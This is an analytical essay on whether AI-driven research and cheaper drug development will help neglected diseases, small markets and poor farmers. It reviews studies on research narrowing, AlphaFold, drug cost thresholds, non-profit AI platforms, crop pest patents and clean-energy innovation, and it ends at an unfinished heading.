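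Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, the impact of earlier work on it and its priority for funders explained almost nothing about why AI use was concentrated in some topics. Data availability did seem to matter. These results weaken the simple explanation that funders direct AI to the problems they prefer. Funders could still have a slower influence by paying for data, because a topic that nobody prioritises today may have data that somebody paid for in the 1990s. The study did not trace who had paid for the data, so it cannot confirm this.

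The study also can't establish that AI caused the narrowing, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Fields with a lot of data may have had a narrower range of topics before anyone used AI in them. The career gains may reflect the kind of scientist who takes up AI early, although the gains persisted in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers. The method misses any AI use that a title and abstract don't mention, such as asking a chatbot for ideas. Most of the evidence comes from older techniques. Papers since 2022 show the same pattern, but they cover only a few years.

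In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared over a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a score that combines novelty with citations. These papers may still resemble one another. If a hundred scientists use the same tool to combine ideas in an unusual way, each paper may be novel compared with earlier work but similar to the other ninety-nine.

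Funders could reinforce the narrowing. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that grant proposals written with AI help were more likely to win NIH funding but differed less from earlier research. If that holds up, a funder could end up supporting more conventional projects without deciding to.

### Ideas from AI agents

In most of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, people chose the topic and used AI to analyse the data. AI agents can now propose the topic as well. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used AI agents to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They combined five agent designs with five language models: four fairly small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each run started from five related papers. Most of the agents could search for more, but only among papers available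 at the time, and all the instructions asked for something novel.

Tang and Yang represented each AI idea as a point in a space where distance reflects difference in meaning, much as Hao and colleagues did with papers. The average distance between pairs of ideas in the same area was 0.554, which was 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for an equal number of the human papers that the agents had started from. The AI ideas were more concentrated in 11 of 12 fields, all but mathematics. They also stayed closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, than later human papers that cited those papers did, at 0.410.

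Both comparisons probably overstate the problem. An idea that draws on five related papers will tend to lie somewhere between them, so a set of such ideas will tend to be less spread out than the papers themselves. A human paper also counts as a follow-up if it cites just one of the five, perhaps in passing, whereas the agent received all five as its subject. A fairer test would give human scientists the same five papers and ask them for ideas.

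Small models don't fully explain the concentration either, because GPT-5.4 produced the most concentrated ideas of the five. By contrast, a survey by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found that some models can produce diverse ideas. They took scientific puzzles from recent papers and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses. Models that answer directly gave similar hypotheses to one another, but the hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as the human authors'. Bao and colleagues supplied the question, whereas Tang and Yang's agents had to find the question too. Current models may be better at giving varied answers than at finding varied questions, and the direction of research depends mostly on the questions.

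Varied ideas lead to varied research only if scientists pursue them. When Bao and colleagues asked thousands of authors to rate the hypotheses, a hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. The preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. Respondents also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work.

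### When AI narrows research and when it widens it

Whether better AI will cure the narrowing is partly a question of incentives. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, treats scientific questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Suppose researchers know a drug's effect at 10 mg and at 50 mg. The uncertainty about a dose in between is

uncertainty = d(X − d) / X

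where X is the gap between the known doses, 40 here, and d is the distance to the nearest known dose. At 20 mg the uncertainty is 7.5, and at 30 mg, in the middle, it reaches its maximum of 10. A doctor who will act only when the uncertainty is 8 or less can prescribe 20 mg but not 30 mg.

Scientists in the model gain credit by making decisions like the doctor's easier. Testing a dose far above 50 mg would reveal more, but it is harder and leaves a wide gap between known points. The model then includes an AI that perfectly answers any question between two known points if the gap is not too wide. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the AI affects the next experiment.

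| Widest gap the AI can fill | Next dose tested | Effect on ambition |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 mg | |
| 10 mg | 80 mg | None, the scientist ignores the AI |
| 20 mg | 70 mg | Lower, so that the AI can fill the gap |
| 60 mg | 110 mg | Higher |

With a moderately capable AI, scientists "work to the AI" by keeping their discoveries within its reach. Gans regards this as efficient for them, since the AI makes each discovery more useful. Only a very capable AI leads them to explore further than they would without it.

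Several variations suggest that strong AI may not solve the problem. In another version of the paper, Gans lets scientists use AI in their own research, which encourages them to fill in established areas. Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025) finds that very capable AI can spread discoveries so thinly that growth slows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds competition. AI helps a company make a radical invention, but it also helps rivals replace it sooner. Under the earlier formula for patent value, with interest at 5%, a patent loses half its value if AI raises the yearly chance of losing the market from 5% to 15%. Companies in the model therefore return to smaller improvements past a certain level of automation.

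The AI systems of late 2026 seem to be in different regimes in different fields. Mathematics looks like the strong regime, since AI has solved famous open problems there and a computer can check the results. AI research may be moving towards the strong regime. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, classified 540 experiments that 18 models had proposed. For models before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of each model's experiments changed the structure of a known method, and the rest tuned or combined existing methods. Laboratory science and medicine still look like the moderate regime, because a model's ideas need slow physical tests and its predictions are least reliable far from existing data. Research on neglected diseases depends on these fields, so progress in mathematics gives little reason to expect similar progress on those diseases.

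### What AlphaFold did to the choice of proteins

AlphaFold2 gives the best evidence on how one AI tool changed what scientists study. In July 2021 its makers released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which the release added little, with the great majority that had none. By the end of 2024, basic research on the unsolved proteins had risen by 16–25% relative to the solved ones. The effect was growing, and was estimated at 35–40% for 2024 alone. Papers on unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, so AlphaFold probably caused the shift.

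The usual worry about data and AI is a streetlight effect, in which researchers choose problems that already have plentiful data. AlphaFold's database avoided part of this problem by providing new information about little-studied proteins, for free and without requiring users to have their own data. Hill and Stein call its release a "floodlight" and note that wider access to data has had similar effects in other settings.

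The shift was small compared with the existing gap. Before the release, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones. If the ratio were ten to one, a 40% rise in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones would lower it to about seven to one.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental protein structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2. Mohnen and Gans found a less hopeful result when they compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For a protein it could confidently predict in full, new structures rose by 41% overall, and further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and structures with a shape unlike any known one fell by 62%.

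These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different activities. A biologist studying what an obscure protein does can now start from a predicted shape, which produces the papers that Hill and Stein counted. For a laboratory that determines structures, the same prediction makes a first experiment on that protein less valuable but simplifies follow-up work, such as seeing how a drug binds to it. Sun and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's, since both concern experimental structures. But Sun and colleagues describe the trend across the whole field, whereas Mohnen and Gans estimate AlphaFold's effect on individual proteins.

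The fall in unusual structures could affect later AI tools, which will be trained partly on the structures laboratories produce now. Laboratories get no reward for making those tools better at proteins unlike those already known. The new structures do include more of the shapes a protein takes while working and more examples of molecules binding to it, which later tools also need. The training data are therefore becoming more detailed for known proteins but adding fewer new kinds of protein.

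Drug research had not followed by 2024. Solved proteins had over 60 times as much early drug testing as unsolved ones, and Hill and Stein found no significant change after the release, though their estimates are imprecise and companies often don't publish such tests. Drug research has long been concentrated on a small share of proteins. Drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them, and much of the attention still goes to proteins that scientists knew before they mapped the human genome. Hill and Stein suggest that companies need to know what a protein does in a disease before they test drugs against it, so the new basic research may eventually lead to drug research.

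### Narrow topics and poor patients

None of these studies measures whether AI moves research away from the problems of poor people. A little-studied human protein may matter for baldness, and a heavily studied one for tuberculosis. Similarly, a hundred papers on different cosmetic procedures would score better on the measures that Hao and colleagues and Tang and Yang used than a hundred papers on one malaria vaccine, because they would cover more topics. If AI concentrated research on a few diseases that kill millions of poor people, research would cover fewer topics but match need better.

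AlphaFold's public database serves research on some neglected pathogens better than others. DeepMind and its partner left out viral proteins for safety reasons, so the database does not cover the viruses that cause rabies, dengue or hepatitis B. Laboratories can run the published software on those proteins themselves, but that takes computing power and skill. The database does cover bacteria and parasites, but its predictions tend to be less reliable for proteins with few known relatives in other species. This probably makes them less reliable for the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis than for humans. Sequencing the genes of related parasites would help, and it costs far less than solving structures.

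The reason to expect harm to the poor is indirect. AI use follows data, and fewer researchers with less money have collected data on diseases of poverty. If AI use leans towards data-rich diseases, it should widen the gap between research effort and disease burden, unless those diseases also do the most harm. Researchers could test this with existing methods by taking the medical papers that Hao and colleagues identified as using AI, sorting them by disease as Schmallenbach and colleagues did, and checking whether they match the burden of disease less closely than other medical papers from the same years.

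## Whether cheaper research reaches small markets

Companies develop a drug if they expect sales to exceed the cost. Even if AI helped research on every disease equally, whatever data existed, a lower cost would therefore make new drugs worth developing only for diseases whose expected sales lie between the old cost and the new one. The rival argument is right that these should include some diseases with small markets. If the cost fell from $1,000 million to $730 million, companies would develop a drug for a disease with expected sales of $900 million, but still not for one with expected sales of $20 million.

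### The threshold for diseases A and B

In the earlier example, each successful drug brings in $5,000 million for disease A and $400 million for disease B. That example left out the fixed cost, which we now assume is $1,000 million per approved drug, including the cost of failed candidates. Companies spend $300 million of this before human trials and $700 million on the trials.

| | Before trials | Trials | Cost per approved drug | Disease B, with sales of $400m |
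|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $300m | $700m | $1,000m | $600m short |
| AI cuts pre-trial costs by 90% | $30m | $700m | $730m | $330m short |
| Trial success doubles | $150m | $350m | $500m | $100m short |
| Both | $15m | $350m | $365m | $35m profit |

Even if AI cut pre-trial costs by 90%, companies would still ignore disease B, because the trials alone would cost $300 million more than the drug could earn. The drug would be profitable only if candidates also succeeded in trials twice as often, so that companies paid for half as many per approval.

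The last row is a best case, because better success rates do not halve every cost. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs from thousands of trial contracts that drug companies signed between 2000 and 2018. By its estimates, of 100 drugs that enter trials, about 60 pass Phase 1, 22 pass Phase 2 and 14 pass Phase 3, and 12 or 13 win approval. A drug that reaches Phase 3 already has a 58% chance of approval, so most of any doubling would have to come earlier. If the whole doubling came in Phase 2, companies would still pay for as many Phase 3 trials per approved drug, and Phase 3 accounts for about half of trial spending. The cost in the example would then be about $540 million rather than $365 million. Disease B would stay unprofitable unless trials also became more than a quarter cheaper.

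The evidence on success rates so far is less encouraging. In IQVIA's comparison of small companies, programmes that used AI did better in Phase 1 but no better in Phase 2. If AI raised Phase 1 success by a quarter and changed nothing later, the $730 million would fall by only about $30 million.

### How the costs divide in practice

The example's split between pre-trial work and trials is realistic. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that pre-trial work accounts for 6.8% of direct spending on a successful drug. The share rises to 27.0% when they include spending on failed candidates, because a company needs about 12 pre-trial candidates for each approved drug but fewer than two Phase 3 candidates. It rises to 40.2% when they also include the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, because companies wait longest to recover the money they spend on pre-trial work. *Changing R&D models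 in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an older estimate of 33% for discovery and pre-trial work and 63% for clinical development.

These shares are uncertain. Data on pre-trial spending are sparse, so Sertkaya and colleagues took the ratio of pre-trial to trial costs from an earlier study of companies' confidential figures.

The total cost of developing a drug matters as much as how that cost is split. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate $879 million per approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital, and other estimates run from $314 million to $4.46 billion. If the total were the often-quoted $2.6 billion, even the best case in the table would leave a cost of about $950 million, more than twice what disease B's drug would earn.

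Drugs against infections are the cheapest to develop in the study, at $379 million on average. A disease that would bring in $400 million in drug sales would therefore just about justify developing an average anti-infective drug, even without AI. Companies still develop very few drugs for tropical infections, which suggests that most of these diseases would bring in far less than that. In an extreme case, Sanofi helped develop fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness, and donates it to African governments. Its sales there are zero, so no reduction in cost would make it profitable.

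The argument that cheaper research will reach small markets is therefore strongest for diseases with modest markets, such as an infection that affects both poor and middle-income countries. For the poorest patients, someone has to create the market, for instance with a purchase guarantee, or pay for the research without expecting sales.

### What cheaper research buys a non-profit

Any saving helps a non-profit developer, because its grants can then pay for more drugs. DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* puts the cost of developing and registering a new drug at €60–190 million, including failures. Combining or repurposing existing drugs costs €4–32 million. Both ranges leave out work that companies contribute for free, worth an average of 12.5% of DNDi's spending.

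*Investing in a global pooled-funding mechanism for late-stage clinical trials* (Zimmerman, Diab and colleagues, 2023) lists the typical cost and chance of success for each phase of work on diseases of poverty. Dividing a phase's cost by the chance that a product entering it eventually succeeds gives the spending on that phase per successful product.

| Phase | Simple new drug | Complex vaccine |
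|---|---|---|
| Pre-clinical | $48m | $590m |
| Phase 1 | $14m | $36m |
| Phase 2 | $22m | $101m |
| Phase 3 | $47m | $210m |
| Total | $131m | $937m |

The vaccine's pre-clinical costs are so high because only about one candidate in 35 succeeds, compared with one in ten for the simple drug. If AI cut pre-clinical costs by 90%, a fixed budget would buy about 50% more drugs and more than twice as many vaccines. This is a better result than the threshold calculation gives for companies, and it supports the rival argument's claim about foundations.

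A 90% cut is probably not achievable, though. The pre-clinical phase in these figures begins after scientists have designed and refined a molecule, which is the work AI has sped up most. The remaining costs are largely for laboratory and animal tests. AI could still help by picking candidates that are less likely to fail, and for vaccines even a modest improvement in the odds of success would be worth a lot.

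Products already in development need money mainly for trials. In *Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases*, Bandara, Chapman and colleagues (2020) counted 754 candidate drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and other products in August 2019. They estimated that taking them all through Phase 3 would cost $21.0 billion, with 62% going to Phase 3 candidates and 12% to pre-clinical ones, and would produce 207 products by 2031, many of them diagnostic tests. According to Policy Cures, the share of neglected-disease products already in clinical trials rose from 40% to 56% between 2015 and the early 2020s.

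Bandara and colleagues also estimated that if the chance of success in every phase were 10% higher, the same candidates would yield 256 products instead of 207, but the total cost would rise from $21.0 billion to $23.0 billion because more candidates would reach the expensive late trials. AI that makes early research more successful could therefore increase the amount donors need to provide. If funding for late trials did not grow, some of the extra candidates would have to wait.

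Money for clinical trials on neglected diseases was already short before AI agents began producing drug candidates. Zimmerman and colleagues note that Phase 3 trials made up 55% of the cost of finishing the 2017 pipeline, yet only 35% of the money for research on these diseases in 2018 went to clinical development and studies after registration. *Health and economic benefits of improving efficiencies in product development* (2024), from the Center for Policy Impact in Global Health, puts the extra need at $1.4–7 billion a year for ten years, a range that also covers emerging infections and maternal health. Even the lower end is a third of what the world spent on neglected-disease research in 2023.

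Cheap design could matter much more for diseases that have no good candidates. Bandara and colleagues estimated that the 39 malaria vaccine candidates of 2019 would produce an average of 0.41 successful vaccines, and that to reliably expect one would take another 144 candidates and $3.3 billion. To get one new drug for each of 12 neglected tropical diseases, developers would need between 109 and 473 more candidates, depending on how novel the drugs had to be. AI could plausibly supply that many candidates, but paying to test them would be harder.

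### Why disease A still goes first when trials are scarce

The example so far has assumed that companies can run every trial that pays for itself. Suppose each additional drug for a disease earns 30% less than the one before, because the drugs compete for the same patients. Successive drugs for disease A would earn $5,000 million, $3,500 million, $2,450 million and so on. A second drug for disease B would earn $280 million.

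| | Drugs for A | Drugs for B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of $1,000m | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of $730m | 6 | 0 |
| Cost of $365m | 8 | 1 |
| Cost of $365m, with room for only eight trial programmes | 8 | 0 |

The third row is the strongest case for the rival argument. Disease B gets its first drug, a large gain for its patients, while disease A gets three more. Disease B's share of the drugs rises, but the gap between the two diseases widens from five drugs to seven.

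In the last row, trial places run out. The eighth drug for disease A would earn $412 million, slightly more than the first drug for disease B, so companies use the last place for A, even though its patients already have seven other treatments. A shortage also raises prices. Trials make up $350 million of the $365 million cost of developing a drug, so if hospitals and trial staff charged just over 10% more, a drug for disease B would no longer make a profit.

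A shortage of investment has the same effect. At a cost of $365 million, the first drug for disease A returns $13.70 for each dollar spent and the drug for disease B returns $1.10. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts venture capital investment in pharmaceuticals at about $24 billion in 2024 and companies' own investment at well over $100 billion. In the same year, the cancer drug pembrolizumab and drugs based on semaglutide, the ingredient in Wegovy, each sold for more than $20 billion. An investor would need an unusual reason to fund a drug for disease B instead of an imitation of one of these.

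For some diseases this model exaggerates the competition for trial places. An obesity trial in Ohio and a sleeping-sickness trial in the Congo need different patients, so neither takes the other's sites, though they do compete for money, specialist staff and manufacturing. The shortage of sites for diseases of poverty is mostly local. Chibale (2026), in *The Role of AI in Drug Discovery in Africa*, reports that Africa hosted 2.2% of the world's clinical trials between 2012 and 2023 while carrying 20% of the global disease burden. Africa would still need more sites built and staffed even if trials in Ohio became cheaper.

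### Hypotheses waiting for tests

The best evidence that testing is already the constraint comes from a September 2026 study in which Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States about how AI had changed their work. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the stage that held them back, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

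Checking AI's output also takes time. According to Hall, 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking the results, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is at least an hour and three quarters a week for someone who saves seven hours. The burden was heaviest in health and the life sciences, where checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

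The survey is a limited test of the argument. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and they reported their own impressions. Their answers did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, though *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports Codreanu's view that many seemed worth considering. The survey also did not ask which diseases the hypotheses concerned, so it shows a backlog but not which diseases get priority.

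The order in which laboratories test hypotheses could matter a great deal. Codreanu suggested scoring hypotheses by how feasible, novel and valuable they are, possibly with AI's help. Such a system would need a definition of value, and expected sales would rank the hypotheses differently from disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. This puts diseases about which little is known at a disadvantage, because research on them is rarely a safe choice.

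Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI systems that read electronic health records could find eligible trial patients faster than staff who go through charts by hand. This should help trials in well-equipped hospitals first. Chibale points out that many African countries lack standardised health records, so a tool that cuts recruitment costs for diseases studied in well-equipped hospitals might do nothing for diseases found mainly in those countries.

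### Forecasts of faster development

Most claims about how much time AI will save are forecasts, and they often cover only part of drug development. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a typical drug spends about 31 months in pre-trial work and another 86 months in trials and regulatory review. If AI cut pre-trial work by 90%, development would take about seven and a half years instead of nearly ten. Companies would welcome this because it leaves more time on the patent, but cutting the total by more than half would require shorter trials.

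Researchers at Duke University modelled the combined effect of adopting AI, coordinating investment, cutting manufacturing costs and reaching the market sooner. They forecast that these changes would save over $9 billion and up to 400 million more lives, according to ITEdgeNews' *Policy Cures Research release new data on the impact of global health*. These totals don't show what AI would do alone.

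In OpenAI's survey, 97.6% of the scientists who responded expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the 250 respondents imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. The figure therefore measures their expectations rather than any actual acceleration.

### What non-profits do with AI now

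Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), a product development partnership founded in 1999, has gone furthest among non-profits in building AI tools for others to use. On 31 March 2026, MMV and the London company deepmirror launched Drug Design for Global Health, or dd4gh (Cullinan, 2026, *New Open Source AI Platform Aims to Accelerate Malaria Drug Discovery*). The platform is free for scientists designing compounds against malaria, tuberculosis, neglected tropical diseases and similar conditions, if the work is non-commercial. The Gates Foundation paid part of the cost.

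A chemist uploads results from earlier experiments, and the software proposes new molecules and predicts which will work. Jeremy Burrows, who heads MMV's drug discovery, says in *Can AI Democratize the Global Fight Against Malaria?* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) that the software can narrow thousands of options to about 20 compounds worth making. The chemist makes and tests those, the models learn from the results, and the cycle repeats. Burrows hopes this will reduce the number of cycles needed to reach a drug candidate. TechInformed reports that uploaded data stay private and that users can start with models already trained on MMV's data.

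Much of MMV's head start comes from those data. Over more than two decades, MMV and about two dozen drug companies have tested millions of compounds against the deadliest malaria parasite. An earlier free tool built on the results, the malaria inhibitor prediction platform (MAIP), predicts whether a compound is likely to be active. In validation exercises, it raised the share of active compounds tenfold. If one compound in 1,000 were normally active (an invented figure), chemists would need to screen about 100 compounds to find one, instead of about 1,000. Nobody has paid for a comparable collection for most neglected tropical diseases, so dd4gh will probably help less with them, at least until its users have added their own results.

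MAIP's tenfold gain comes at one of the cheapest steps in drug development, and dd4gh is too new to have produced a medicine. Even the first step after the software has finished, making the compound, can be slow in Africa because chemists may wait a long time for ingredients. MMV sensibly includes information on local supplies in dd4gh, so that the software favours molecules chemists can make soon.

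African laboratories have also built their own tools. H3D, a drug discovery centre that Chibale founded at the University of Cape Town in 2010, had no AI expertise when it began working with the non-profit Ersilia Open Source Initiative in 2021. Together they introduced ZairaChem, software trained on H3D's own collection of compounds to predict which new ones are likely to be active against malaria or tuberculosis. It needs little computing power, and the centre retrains its models every six months. According to Think Global Health, this lets scientists spend scarce money on the most promising molecules. H3D now applies the software to drug-resistant bacteria as well. It also helps to run a network, funded with $7.2 million from the Gates Foundation and the British charity LifeArc, that had linked 21 research institutions in eight African countries by 2024.

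Burrows and Chibale disagree somewhat about what holds African users back. Burrows says good internet connections often exist and the main barriers are software prices and slow deliveries. Chibale counts connectivity among the major challenges, along with scarce data, limited digital records and scientists' distrust of predictions they cannot inspect. Both may be right about different laboratories.

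H3D uses AI to predict which genes affect more than 30 malaria and tuberculosis drugs, so that doctors can adjust doses. Dosing problems caused by genetic differences usually appear only after a drug reaches patients. When Zimbabwe adopted the HIV drug efavirenz as a first-line treatment in 2015, many patients suffered serious side effects. The standard dose was too high for many Zimbabweans because a genetic variation that slows the breakdown of the drug is found in about 20% of Africans but as few as 3% of Europeans and Americans. H3D's predictions could improve treatment without any new drug, but doctors would still have to confirm the new doses in patients.

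DNDi's work on fexinidazole shows how long the later stages can take. In 2005 DNDi began searching for abandoned compounds that might work against parasites, and found fexinidazole in Sanofi's collection. Sanofi joined the project in 2009, after successful tests in animals, and the drug was approved for sleeping sickness in 2018. Even if AI had cut the first four years to a few months, patients would still have waited about nine years. The project cost more than $64 million, according to Think Global Health. It also reports that recorded cases of sleeping sickness fell from about 28,000 in 1999 to 430 in 2025.

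DNDi, MMV and the antibiotic developer GARDP signed an agreement in June 2026 that tackles some of these delays without relying on AI. DNDi and GARDP already share manufacturing expertise, and DNDi and MMV plan a joint platform to speed up the registration of new drugs (GARDP, 2026). DNDi and its partners need the help because only seven of the 15 large drug companies that once worked with DNDi still do, and such companies supplied compounds, factories and experience that software cannot replace. AI companies with their own programmes, such as Anthropic, might take over some of the early research, but they do not run trials in the Congo.

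Manufacturing also delays African trials. Few factories on the continent make active drug ingredients, and importing small batches for a trial can be extremely expensive. A South African facility called FuturePHARMA is trying to lower the cost by making drugs continuously instead of in batches. Once a drug is approved, somebody has to buy it for patients who cannot pay. Nine out of ten donor countries reduced their pledges to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria for 2026, so a better malaria drug could be approved sooner and then wait for a buyer.

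## The same question in farming, climate and long-term risk

Insurers, governments and donors pay for most medicines, so the link between sales and research might partly result from the unusual way health care is paid for. Farmers, by contrast, mostly buy their own seed and pesticide. The insects and diseases that attack a crop also differ between countries, which makes it easier to see whose problems researchers work on.

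### Crop pests in rich and poor countries

The corn rootworm is a serious pest of American maize. Pesticides tend to breed resistant insects, and rotating maize with other crops stopped working once the rootworm began eating those too. After decades of research, companies developed a maize that blocks genes the insect needs to attack the plant. CGIAR, an international network of farm research centres, cites a projection that this maize will save American growers billions of dollars a year, but thinks it is unlikely to directly help farmers elsewhere.

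Maize in Africa has different pests from maize in rich countries. The economist Jacob Moscona (2023) found 5 biotechnology patents on the African stalk borer, whose caterpillars tunnel into maize stems, compared with 5,007 and 327 on two maize pests of rich countries.

Maize is typical. Moscona and Karthik Sastry, another economist, used data on where each known crop pest and disease occurs and which plants it attacks. They searched agricultural patents worldwide for these pests and identified the inventors' countries. On average, a country's inventors had 1.7 patents for each pest present in their country and 0.1 for each pest absent from it. Pests found in the United States had an average of 57.2 patents each worldwide, compared with 11.1 for other pests. The contrast is sharpest for pests that live in only one country, with 42.1 patents for each American pest, 1.9 for each Indian pest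 and 1.0 for each Brazilian one.

India has far more farmers than the United States, so the number of people with the problem cannot explain these figures. How much farmers spend and where researchers work explain them better. About half of all private investment in farm research takes place in the United States, according to the Joint Center for History and Economics' *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*. Patent counts probably exaggerate the gap, though, because public institutes in India can breed resistant crops without patenting them.

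The imbalance does harm because crops bred for Iowa don't grow equally well everywhere. Suppose a crop has 20 serious pests in each country, and the United States shares 15 of them with Country X but only five with Country Y. Seed that resists all the American pests would protect against three-quarters of the pests in Country X and a quarter in Country Y. Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, measured this mismatch for many crops and found that where it was larger, fewer new varieties arrived from the leading countries and farmers produced less. The mismatch differs between crops within the same country, which helps separate its effect from that of poverty, since poverty holds back every crop.

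Moscona and Sastry estimate that unsuitable technology explains 15–20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries. The estimate relies on an economic model as well as data, so it is less certain than the patent counts. Other causes, such as machinery and irrigation, account for the rest. But 15–20% is a large share for one cause, which suggests that where research is done matters. If Brazil or India did much more farm research, countries with similar pests would benefit too.

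AI could make it cheaper to design crops for small markets. This may work better in farming than in medicine, because breeders can test a crop in fields over a few seasons without recruiting patients. The AI tools that companies now sell to farmers are less promising. SciDev.Net's *Big tech leave poor farmers sidelined in AI revolution* (2026) describes a report in which IPES-Food, a panel of experts on food systems, warns that agricultural and technology companies are pricing AI out of small farmers' reach and locking farmers into expensive systems.

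### Why research can stay with polluting technology

Carbon emissions, like other harms that buyers and sellers don't pay for, skew research as well as consumption. In Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, scientists choose each period between improving "clean" machines and "dirty" ones, which pollute. The profit from clean research relative to dirty research is the product of three ratios, if both kinds of machine are equally easy to improve:

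relative profit = price effect × market-size effect × productivity effect

The price and market-size effects are the same as in the theory of skilled workers' machines. The productivity effect is an advantage for whichever technology is already better, since each success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, and 10% of a good machine is worth more than 10% of a poor one. If users can easily replace dirty energy with clean energy, the price effect is too weak to offset the other two. The formula then becomes, approximately,

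relative profit = (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A_c and A_d measure how advanced the clean and dirty technologies are, α is the share of income that goes to machines, and ε measures how easily users can switch between the two kinds of energy. With α = 1/3 and ε = 3, values that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the exponent is 4/3. The table adds their assumption that research improves a technology by 2% a year.

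| Lead of dirty technology | Profit from clean research, relative to dirty | Subsidy needed to make clean research pay equally | Years until clean technology catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | None | 0 |
| Twice as advanced | 0.40 | 152% of profits | 35 |
| Four times as advanced | 0.16 | 535% of profits | 70 |

With no subsidy, every scientist in the model works on dirty technology, which makes it even more profitable to work on. If dirty technology starts out twice as advanced as clean technology, it will be four times as advanced after 35 years. A government that waits until then will need a larger subsidy, and will need it for twice as long, than if it had started at once. Once clean technology has caught up, scientists choose it for their own profit and the government can end the subsidy.

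AI would speed up this process in either direction. If it doubled the yearly improvement from 2% to 4%, dirty technology would double its lead in about 18 years instead of 35, but a subsidy would also close a twofold gap in that time. Faster research therefore makes it more harmful to delay a subsidy and cheaper to start one early.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that governments should combine the subsidy with a carbon tax, because the tax makes polluters pay for the damage from their current emissions, while the subsidy corrects the direction of research. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be far higher, which would reduce production more than necessary. In one of their simulations, it would start 40 times higher than with a subsidy. Delay usually does even more harm than relying on a tax alone. In the worst case they report, waiting ten years is as harmful as losing 8.5% of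 consumption.

In the model, the subsidy can be temporary only if ε is at least 1.5 (with α = 1/3). Acemoglu and colleagues assume a value for ε rather than estimate it. Between 1 and 1.5, better clean technology makes the economy richer, which raises the use of dirty energy too, so the policy has to be permanent. Below 1, clean and dirty energy work only in combination, and the economy can avoid disaster only by ceasing to grow. Acemoglu and colleagues consider values well above 1.5 realistic because electricity does the same work whatever its source, provided that suppliers can store and transport it.

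### The evidence from cars

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas on car patents. They studied 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1965 and 2005, and counted only inventions valuable enough for their owners to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty.

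Fuel prices served as a stand-in for a carbon tax. They differ between countries mainly because of tax, and carmakers differ in where they sell. General Motors depends more on American drivers and Toyota more on Japanese ones, so a rise in Japanese fuel tax gives Toyota the stronger reason to change its research. When fuel prices rose for a company's customers, the company filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. In one version of the analysis, a 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with about 8% more clean patents.

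That result depends somewhat on how one classifies hybrids. When Aghion and colleagues counted them as improvements to petrol cars, the 8% figure fell to 5–6% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They attributed this to having fewer clean patents to analyse. The main results held when they excluded hybrids.

Past research also mattered. Companies with many dirty patents tended to file more of them, and so did companies whose inventors lived in countries where other firms did dirty research. Clean research also reinforced itself. Aghion and colleagues then simulated the future from 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the accumulated stock of clean patents overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030, while a permanent 40% rise in prices brought the date forward to 2020. When they removed the influence of past research, the same price rise had much less effect. That influence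 makes the direction of research hard to change at first, but helps preserve a change once policy has achieved one.

These simulations are rough, and a patent for an electric car does not show how cleanly a country generates its electricity. The general finding that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices has held up better than any single estimate. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of the field, reports ample evidence for it.

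### People who are not yet born

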